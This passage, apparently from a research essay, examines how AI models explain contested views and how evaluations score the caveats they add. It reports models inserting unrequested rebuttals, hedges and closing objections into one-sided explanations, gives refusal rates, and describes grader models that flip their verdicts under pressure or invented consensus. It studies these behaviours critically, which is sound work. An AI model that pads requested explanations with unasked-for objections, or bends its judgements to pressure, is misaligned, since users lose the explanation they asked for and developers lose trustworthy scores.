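An account can also mislead when it includes only arguments that supporters really make. Aikin and Casey describe the *weak man*, in which a critic picks the weakest of these arguments, refutes it, and implies that the whole case is wrong. Their example is someone who dismisses local food because it saves little fuel, ignoring its supporters' other reasons. An answer that interleaves arguments with rebuttals risks this whenever the model chooses arguments because they are easy to rebut. In the *hollow man*, the critic invents a silly position and attributes it to nobody in particular, often with the words "some say". A model can do the same by writing "supporters argue" before a claim that no supporter makes.

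### Objections to the test

People who hold a view disagree among themselves, so there may be no single version to imitate. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco recalls that she asked stranger questions in the second year, and that several atheists then accused each other of being fakes. She suspected that two Christians scored low in 2012 because her Christian readers were fairly conservative. In 2011, a writer who claimed to be both Christian and atheist convinced 43 per cent of Christians that he was one of them, and it is hard to say what figure would have been right.

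Comparison with genuine texts deals with part of this. If real supporters of height limits convince only 60 per cent of other supporters, a model needs to convince only about 60 per cent too. The developer can also define the group more narrowly, for example as residents who have objected to a tower, or report results for each faction. But a model that describes only the largest of three factions may pass with most judges and still misinform the user about the other two.

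Judges can also mistake style for understanding. A Catholic did very well as an atheist in Libresco's first test because many atheist judges thought that no Christian would like a particular webcomic. *The Ideological Turing Test*, a proposal for running the test online, warns that such *shibboleths* (signs of belonging to a group) may be easier to imitate than good arguments. People who really hold a view can also lack these signs. After a similar contest about "social justice" politics, one supporter reported in *Intellectual Turing Test Results* that 75 per cent of readers had believed the entry he wrote as an opponent. His honest entry tied for least convincing among those by real supporters, which he put down to writing it in a hurry.

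Real holders of a view may also write differently when they know they are in a contest. A commenter on Libresco's article argued that a sincere Christian does best by writing what people expect of a typical Christian. An impostor then only has to imitate the same stereotype. Libresco had told participants to be honest, but honest participants can still choose what to emphasise. One remedy is to use statements that holders wrote for some other purpose, such as letters to a planning office.

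Follow-up questions help detect memorised phrases. A model that can repeat supporters' point about sunlight might fail to predict what they would say about a tower that shades only a car park. Caplan's original design included an hour of such questions, and the written versions are weaker without them. In Brand and colleagues' study, people who said they often researched a topic, or discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. This gives some support to the objection about memorised phrases, because those people should do better if the test measures understanding well, although people may also be poor judges of how much they have learned.

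Passing an ideological Turing test is not evidence that the view explained is true. Caplan thought it counts against a position if well-informed people can explain it and still reject it, but this inference fails for a model. A model that can speak convincingly for both sides of the height dispute hasn't rejected either, so a user can't learn from its success which side is right.

*On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a stricter version of the test that would connect passing with the merits of a view. The impostor must also leave out no relevant information, avoid making the other side look irrational, hold up in long debates with expert judges, and have an answer to every argument she would herself use against the view. According to the paper, someone who can do all this must accept that the other side is rational from some perspective, and can't have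 a knockdown argument against it.

A reply published with the proposal points out that a person may fail this version because she represents the view accurately. For example, a parent may oppose the MMR vaccine because he thinks nobody has compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children. An impostor can state his reason exactly, but when the judges bring up the studies that did compare them, she fails because she has no good answer, just as he would have none. The stricter test measures how well a view can be defended, so the original is the better measure of whether someone has described it faithfully.

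### What models know about holders' reasons

Models have an advantage over most people who take the test, since they have been trained on a great deal of writing by holders of nearly every view. They can also pass as human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people judged GPT-4, playing a persona, to be human 54 per cent of the time. But a judge may reject a model's text because it sounds machine-written rather than because it seems to come from someone who doesn't hold the view. The developer could have the model rewrite the genuine statements in the same style, so that only the content differs.

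A model used as the judge can also make mistakes. In May 2024, Mastroianni and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 48 of their party statements, and it classified even more of the false ones as genuine than people did. Newer models may do better, but a developer would first have to check their judgments against those of people who hold the view.

The best recent evidence on whether models know the full range of people's reasons is *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, June 2026). It used 195 New York Times debates, in which 1,039 invited writers had answered questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Five models from different companies answered the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. It agreed with two human annotators on this broad judgement 93 per cent of the time.

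An argument counted as unique if no other in its group matched it. If two of five writers make the same argument, for example, 60 per cent of the arguments are unique. Across the debates, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. On cleanliness, all five models said that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. The human writers also discussed purification rituals, cultural differences and the futility of trying to control life in the suburbs.

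Part of this gap arises because the newspaper's editors presumably invited people who would disagree in interesting ways. The models may also have been able to produce more arguments than they did. When Kim and colleagues asked for essays as varied as possible, a typical model recovered 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models recovered 98 per cent of the arguments made by more than one writer, but only 68 per cent of those made by a single writer.

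This is partly reassuring for explanations of a view, because models seem to know the common reasons, which a newcomer most needs. They are more likely to miss unusual reasons, such as that of a resident who supports a height limit because she likes to see the sky. About half of the varied arguments matched nothing any human writer had said. Each debate had only about five writers, so this doesn't prove that the models invented those arguments, but it shows why asking for more reasons isn't a safe way to learn why people actually hold the view.

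In another condition, Kim and colleagues gave a model one writer's main argument, tone and an anonymous biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. This is close to an imitation test, except that nobody who held the views judged the essays. The models still tended to give the same supporting reasons as one another, though somewhat less than without the extra information. Their reasons were also more general and more hedged than people's. When the models answered yes-or-no questions without extra guidance, 63 per cent of their essays took a strong stance, compared with 76 per cent of the human ones. A supporter might recognise every reason in such an account of her view and still think the writer sounded less convinced than she is.

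In a small test in *ArgBench* (2026), people rated counter-arguments that four fairly small models had written to 50 posts from an online debating forum. The models were slightly better at opposing a post than at supporting their opposition with good reasoning. Larger models may not share this weakness, but it is a problem for interleaved answers, which need a competent rebuttal to every point.

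## Measuring caveats in model answers and their effect on readers

A supporter of height limits can say whether one explanation of her view is faithful, but a developer has to check thousands of answers to measure how often a model inserts objections. Developers usually use a *grader model* for this, an AI model that scores other models' answers against written instructions (a *rubric*). The best-known scores show whether an answer contains caveats but not where they are. To learn how placement affects readers, researchers would need to record where caveats appear and run an experiment with readers.

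### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an evaluation called Paired Prompts. Each pair has two requests on the same contentious topic from opposing sides, for example one about Democratic health policy and one about Republican health policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and nine types of task. The tasks include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, evaluating the evidence, saying whether the model would support a policy, and telling a funny story.

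Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. *Even-handedness* is high if both requests in a pair get equally deep, engaged and well-supported answers. *Opposing perspectives* is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side through qualifications, caveats or uncertainty, including "however" and "although" statements. *Refusals* is the share of requests that a model declines. The table shows the four models that acknowledged opposing perspectives most often.

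| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| xAI Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Meta Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic first reported that Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing perspectives 28 per cent of the time, and corrected the figure to 35 per cent eleven days later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97 per cent, although it acknowledged opposing perspectives less often than any other model in the table. So a model can treat two sides alike without adding many objections. Llama 4 mentioned the other side almost as often as Grok 4 but treated the two sides much less equally.

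Some of these differences may come from system prompts, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with theirs but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

The rate of opposing perspectives also averages over different tasks. Someone who asks a model to evaluate the evidence for a policy needs to hear the evidence against it, while someone who asks for an argument for the policy doesn't. Suppose one model mentions the other side in every evaluation and never in an argument, and a second model does the reverse. If the two kinds of request are equally common, both models score 50 per cent, although only the first does what users asked.

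### Do graders agree?

Anthropic had other models grade some of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5's verdict on whether a pair of answers was even-handed matched GPT-5's in 92 per cent of cases and Opus 4.1's in 94 per cent. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed in only 85 per cent of cases.

Graders agree more often by chance when most pairs pass. Two graders who each approved 90 per cent of pairs at random would agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The 92 per cent agreement is better than that, but only by 10 percentage points.

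For opposing perspectives, Anthropic reports only the correlation between different graders' overall scores for the models. It was 0.89 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 as graders, and 0.76 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Both are lower than the correlations for even-handedness and refusals. If Anthropic calculated the 0.76 from the six models it tested, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.97, so a different grader might rank the models quite differently.

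The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one source of disagreement between GPT-5 and Claude as graders. In a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them said only that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. Claude failed such pairs. An answer like that offers caveats without explaining the view, so a developer who cares about requests to explain a view should prefer Claude's stricter grading.

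### Whether a higher score is better

Anthropic repeats the evaluation in its *system cards*, the reports of test results it publishes with new models. According to the 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the model acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8 per cent of answers on Claude's website, compared with 59.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most likely of any recent Claude model to acknowledge them on the website, according to its *System Card*, published on 1 September 2026. Anthropic revises the evaluation between releases, so these rates aren't strictly comparable with the 46 per cent for Opus 4.1.

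The charts in the Fable 5.1 card label this score "Higher is better". In 2025 Anthropic explained that a higher rate means a model considers counter-arguments more often. But *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, uses the same rubric and calls the quality "hedging", scored from 1 (most direct) to 5 (most hedged). Developers will probably be pleased to read about a rise in "consideration of counter-arguments" but may look for the cause of a rise in "hedging".

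Whichever of the two names is used, the rise may or may not help someone who asked for one side's case. Anthropic's system prompt tells Claude to end such answers with opposing perspectives, so a model that follows this instruction perfectly should score close to 100 per cent on those requests. Part of the score on Claude's website therefore reflects how well the model follows the instruction. The rest could come from closing paragraphs that a user can skip or from a "however" after every reason, and the percentage doesn't show which.

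Anthropic ignored the position of caveats because it was comparing two answers, and wording varies naturally. If it had required "although" to appear at the same point in both, such as within the first ten words, models would rarely have passed. Ignoring position is sensible for detecting political bias, but it also means that the interleaved and end-placement versions of the three-storey case would get the same credit for opposing perspectives.

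The even-handedness score detects caveats that a model attaches to only one side. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 sometimes did this on requests for persuasive writing, while Opus 5 more often matched its caveats across the two sides. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, improved similarly. It scored 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5, and the gains came from requests for funny political stories and requests to convince the user of a position. But a model that added caveats equally to both sides' arguments would also score well.

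### Other ways to score an answer

In the political bias evaluation it published in October 2025, OpenAI makes an exception for users who want one side. The company wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking then scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
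- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

One-sided coverage is a fault only if the user hasn't asked for a one-sided explanation, so a plain case for height limits would pass.

The grader still has to interpret the user's request. One of OpenAI's sample questions is why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the southern border. Most people would take this as a request for conservatives' reasons. A grader that took it as a general question about immigration would mark down an answer that gave only those reasons, and a model trained on its scores would learn to add opposing arguments.

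The five faults the grader checks for do not include adding too many objections. The grader might count a rebuttal in the model's own voice as a political opinion, but it would have no obvious reason to mark down the same rebuttal if it began with "critics say", however badly it interrupted the explanation. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier models, and estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's actual answers show signs of political bias. The second figure is low partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions. Neither figure shows how well the models explain a view.

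Some evaluations reward a model simply for mentioning a dispute. *DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality. An answer gets 1 for *dispute awareness* if a grader model classifies it as acknowledging the debate, and 0 otherwise. The reward makes sense for those questions because they are about an issue, not one side's case. If a developer applied it to a request for the case for height limits, an answer that only made the case would get 0. An answer with one opening sentence about a dispute would get 1, and so would an answer with a rebuttal after every point.

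The second DebateQA score would be easier to adapt. For each question, Xu and colleagues prepared several partial answers, each of which states one point of view and explains it at length. They show a small language model the answer under test, ask it to restate that answer, and calculate how improbable each of the prepared answers would be as a reply. The measure is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*)

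Here *N* is the number of tokens in the prepared answer and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to the *i*-th token. If every token had a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8. If the answer under test covers a point of view, the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens in the prepared answer, so the perplexity is lower. Xu and colleagues add up the perplexities for all the points of view, and a low total means good coverage.

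A developer could replace the different points of view with different reasons that supporters of height limits have given. A low total would then mean that an explanation covered the supporters' case well, and adding objections would not improve the score. The developer would have to check the score against supporters' own judgements before relying on it. Xu and colleagues did something similar when they compared their score with three people's rankings of 500 model answers.

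### Counting "may" and "however"

The easiest method is to have software count words that often signal a caveat. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) did this in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* with nine models' defences of their decisions on 200 moral dilemmas. They put critical questions to each model, and two of the nine models judged all the replies, including their own. The researchers then counted four groups of words: modal verbs such as "may", expressions of personal doubt, contrasting words such as "however", and words that limit how often or how widely a claim applies.

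Defences that gave poor grounds for their claims had 13.4 modal verbs per 1,000 words, compared with 8.8 in the others. Length didn't explain this, since the weakest and strongest defences were about equally long. Contrasting words were slightly more common in defences with poor grounds (2.4 per 1,000 words against 2.2), but less common in defences that failed to deal with the questions as a whole (1.6 against 2.3). Henselmans and colleagues suggest that a speaker can use the same word to back away from a claim or to engage with an objection.

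In an explanation of a view, "but" can introduce either an objection to the view or a defense of it. A critic of low-rise housing might say, "But tall buildings with wide gaps between them can let in as much sun." A supporter might answer a critic, "But closely packed terraces can house many people." A count of "but" would include both sentences, although the second is part of the view the model was asked to explain.

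A rebuttal may also contain none of the words on the list. The interleaved and end-placement versions of the three-storey case contain the same three objections. The software would count three contrasts in the first, which uses "however", "but" and "yet" once each, and none in the second, which introduces its objections with "Critics answer that".

### How firmly a grader holds its verdict

A grader model can read for meaning, which word counts can't, but its verdicts may be unstable. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models as graders on material from six collections, including answers to 50 of Anthropic's pairs, which the models graded for hedging. The researchers chose material likely to leave graders unsure, then repeated the question, changed irrelevant details or challenged the verdict.

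The table shows how often the graders changed their verdicts on hedging. On the five-point scale, only a move of at least two points counted as a change. Repetition and irrelevant changes altered 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model, while challenges altered far more.

| Challenge to the grader | Yes-or-no verdict | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 12% | 13% |
| A counter-argument | 30% | 11% |
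| An expert's authority | 39% | 16% |
| An invented consensus against the verdict | 54% | 32% |
| Another model arguing over ten turns | 64% | 72% |

The rates for repetition are a better guide to everyday reliability, because nobody argues with the grader in an ordinary evaluation. The higher rates suggest that graders apply no firm boundary between acceptable directness and hedging. The political answers had no correct labels, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the changed verdicts were improvements. On the other collections, the changes mostly made the verdicts less accurate.

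Of the signs that were easy to measure, disagreement among the graders before anyone challenged them best predicted that a verdict would change. A developer could therefore have several models grade each answer and ask people to check any on which the models disagree.

### A count that records placement

To measure interleaving, a developer could have people or models label each sentence of an answer, instead of asking them whether the whole answer acknowledges opposing views.

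| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposition | States a point of the requested view, including a holder's answer to an objection | Low roofs let sunlight reach pavements. |
| Attribution | Says whose view it is | Supporters of a three-storey limit make the following case. |
| Hedge | States a point less firmly than its holders do | Low roofs may let sunlight reach pavements. |
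| Rebuttal | Gives a reason against a point and leaves it unanswered by holders | However, a low limit means fewer people on the street. |

A sentence that fits several labels gets the one lowest in the table. For example, "Critics answer that a low limit leaves fewer residents to fill the street" attributes its claim to critics, but it is mainly a rebuttal. A warning such as "check your local planning law first" would need a fifth label, but none of the three-storey versions contains a warning like this.

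The next step is to measure the rebuttals' share of the words and count the *switches*, which are places where the text moves into or out of rebuttal from one sentence to the next. The table gives both figures for the four arrangements of the three-storey case, with E for exposition, A for attribution and R for rebuttal.

| Arrangement | Labels in order | Words in rebuttals | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
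| Plain | E E E | 0 of 54 (0%) | 0 |
| Opening frame | A E E E | 0 of 68 (0%) | 0 |
| Interleaved | E R E R E R | 40 of 94 (43%) | 5 |
| End placement | E E E R | 41 of 97 (42%) | 1 |

The last two versions have almost the same share of rebuttals but very different numbers of switches, a difference the opposing-perspectives score misses. The share needs to be counted in words. If it were counted in sentences, rebuttals would make up half of the interleaved version and a quarter of the end-placement version, only because the end-placement version puts the critics' three objections in one long sentence.

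The number of switches doesn't show whether a single block of objections comes first or last. The vaccine answer has one switch whether it opens or ends with the correction. The developer can add a third number, the share of the holders' case that comes before the first rebuttal. This is 100 per cent when the rebuttals come last, 0 per cent when they come first, and 43 per cent in the interleaved three-storey example, where 23 of the supporters' 54 words come before the first "However".

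Hedges should be counted separately, because an answer can have "may", "arguably" or "could potentially" in every sentence but no rebuttals or switches. The labeller also has to know how firmly supporters of the view make each claim, or she will mistake their own "usually" for a hedge added by the model. Asking a sample of supporters could settle doubtful cases.

Longer answers have more sentence breaks where a switch can occur, so the developer should divide the number of switches by the number of breaks. The interleaved version switches at all five of its sentence breaks, and the end-placement version switches at one of its three.

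A rebuttal can also appear in the same sentence as the point it answers, as in "Although a low limit means fewer people on the street, low buildings keep residents in touch with it." The labeller should split this sentence after "street", because she will miss a switch if she treats it as one unit. If such switches aren't counted, a model trained to reduce its switches could learn to put rebuttals in subordinate clauses, and its explanations would be just as hard to follow.

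The right value for each of these numbers depends on the request. An explanation that follows Anthropic's rule should have one switch, near the end, but if the view includes a false factual claim, the explanation may need two more to correct it on the spot. The numbers are most useful for comparing a model with its predecessor, or its answers to opposite requests. A developer could calculate them from existing Paired Prompts answers, analyzing requests to argue for a position separately.

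### An experiment with readers

Researchers can count how often a model interrupts its explanations with caveats. To learn whether the interruptions do any harm, they would have to assign readers at random to different arrangements of the same answer and test them afterwards.

The comparison between interleaved and end placement matters most, and the two versions should differ only in where the rebuttals appear. The three-storey examples don't quite meet this standard, because the objections come from "critics" only in the end-placement version. In the experiment, each rebuttal should be a separate sentence beginning "Critics say that", so that the researchers can move it without changing a word.

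Neutral sentences, such as an explanation of how planners define a storey, can make the plain and opening-frame versions as long as the other two. Half the readers of each of these two versions should see the neutral sentences after the individual points, and the other half should see them at the end. If neutral interruptions reduce understanding as much as rebuttals do, the problem is breaking up the explanation. If only rebuttals reduce it, the problem is hearing an objection so early.

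Every reader should see the request before the answer, or preferably choose the request from a list and send it. Someone who knows that she asked for the supporters' case may react differently from someone who reads the same text without knowing what was asked.

#### True and false premises

Half the readers should get a case with correct facts, and the other half a case with a factual mistake. An invented city would let the researchers control the facts. Suppose supporters say the city has 400 empty plots. In the true version it does have 400, and the critics reply that many are too small for housing. In the false version it has only 150, and the critics reply with the correct number.

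Research on refutation texts and fact-check labels suggests that an immediate reply should help readers learn the correct number, but research on stories and sources suggests that it could make the supporters' reasoning harder to grasp. Researchers could include both kinds of premise in one experiment to test whether the best place for a reply depends on what the reply does.

Some readers of the plain version would believe the wrong number for a week. This would do little harm, because the city doesn't exist and the researchers would tell everyone the truth at the end. The same experiment with false claims about vaccines would be harder to justify.

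#### Supporters, opponents and undecided readers

The researchers should ask people for their views on height limits several days beforehand, then recruit equal numbers of supporters, opponents and undecided people. They should randomly assign the arrangements within each group.

Undecided readers who know little about the subject give the clearest test of understanding, because whatever they can say afterwards about the supporters' case probably came from the answer, whereas a supporter may list reasons she already knew. Supporters and opponents are more useful for questions about fairness. The two groups are likely to disagree about how fair any version of the answer is, so researchers should compare ratings of the different versions within each group.

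| Outcome | What readers do |
|---|---|
| Recall | Write down the supporters' reasons and explain how each one supports the limit |
| Attribution | Say whether supporters, critics or neither made each claim on a list |
| Recognition by holders | Write the supporters' case for a friend, which other supporters then judge |
| Fairness | Rate how fair the answer was to each side, and whether it was what they asked for |
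| Belief | Rate their agreement with the limit from 0 to 100, and estimate the number of empty plots |

The recall score should give separate credit for reasons and for the links between them. A reader who remembers that low buildings have something to do with neighbours, but not why that supports the height limit, has learned only part of the argument. In the attribution test, a reader who guesses among three options will get about a third right on average, so a score of 40 per cent is only slightly better than chance.

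To measure recognition by holders, supporters who haven't read the model's answer should judge the readers' accounts. They say whether each account gives their reasons and whether it adds doubts they don't have. This works like an ideological Turing test of the reader instead of the model. It would also reveal errors that a recall score might miss, such as when a reader remembers all three reasons but writes that supporters admit tall buildings let in as much sun.

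Readers should answer the questions about recall, attribution and belief again a week later. Taking a memory test can strengthen memory, so a random half of the readers should skip the first round. The researchers also need to check whether more people drop out of one group than another. If opponents who disliked the plain version didn't come back, the remaining readers of that version would look more favourable to the limit than the full group would have.

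### How many readers

The number of readers depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and *n* the number of people in each group. The standard error of the difference is then √(2/*n*). For an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 per cent level, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that lifts the chance of crossing it from 50 to 80 per cent. Solving for *n* gives

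*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²

The experiment needs about 390 people per group to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2 and about 1,570 to detect *d* = 0.1, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample size.

Effects of this size are realistic. The median correlation of about 0.10 in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of persuasive choices is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2, and the correlation of −0.05 for leaving objections unanswered to about −0.1. Those figures are for persuasion, so effects on recall could be larger or smaller. If a fifth of readers don't return after a week, researchers need to recruit about 490 people per group to detect a *d* of 0.2, or about 1,960 to detect a *d* of 0.1.

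The full design has 24 combinations of four arrangements, two kinds of premise and three groups of readers. With 65 people in each combination, or 1,560 in total, each arrangement would have 390 readers, enough to detect a difference of *d* = 0.2 between two arrangements across everyone. Testing whether placement matters more for one kind of premise than the other takes many more people, because the researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own error. To detect an effect of the same size, they would need about 780 people in each of four groups (two arrangements for each kind of premise). That is about 3,100 people, compared with 780 for a comparison of two arrangements.

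Asking people about their beliefs before they read the answer reduces the number of participants needed. If their earlier and later ratings have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the earlier rating multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.8, the 1,570 people per group fall to about 570. This adjustment doesn't work for recall, because people can't be tested on an answer before they read it.

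Testing several outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. With five independent tests at the 5 per cent level, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one will look significant even if arrangement has no effect. To reduce this risk, researchers can name one main outcome in advance, such as undecided readers' recall after a week, or require significance at the 1 per cent level for each outcome. The stricter level raises the number of readers needed to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2 from 390 to about 580 per group.

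### More than one subject, and rebuttals of equal strength

An experiment about building heights alone could give a very precise answer, but it would hold only for building heights. If the effect of interleaving varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.2, the result from one topic may be that far from the average effect, however many people take part. With *k* topics, the uncertainty from this source falls to 0.2/√*k*. Even with unlimited readers, an experiment would need at least 32 topics to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1, though each reader needs to see only one topic.

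Some topics should call for a chain of reasoning and others for a list of separate advantages, because interruptions probably do more damage to a chain. The researchers could also use the sentence count to check that, on every topic, the interleaved and end-placement versions have the same share of rebuttals but clearly different numbers of switches.

Rebuttal strength can't explain a difference between interleaved and end placement, since both versions contain the same sentences, but it could explain why either differs from the plain version. If rebuttals as brief as those in the three-storey case had no effect on belief, that might only show that those rebuttals were weak.

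Before the experiment, a separate group of people should rate how convincing each point and each rebuttal is, without seeing them together. The researchers can then choose pairs of similar strength and length. They could also give half the readers bare rebuttals and half rebuttals with reasons, since models write both kinds. A weak objection in the middle of an explanation may interrupt readers as much as a strong one while teaching them less about the critics' case.

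A team with little money could start with only undecided readers and true premises, and compare interleaved caveats with caveats placed at the end. With 780 people spread over 32 subjects, there would be about 24 readers for each subject. If both groups recalled the same number of reasons on average, and the effect varied between subjects as in the example above, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.16 standard deviations. That would rule out a large effect of placement on recall, but not a small one.
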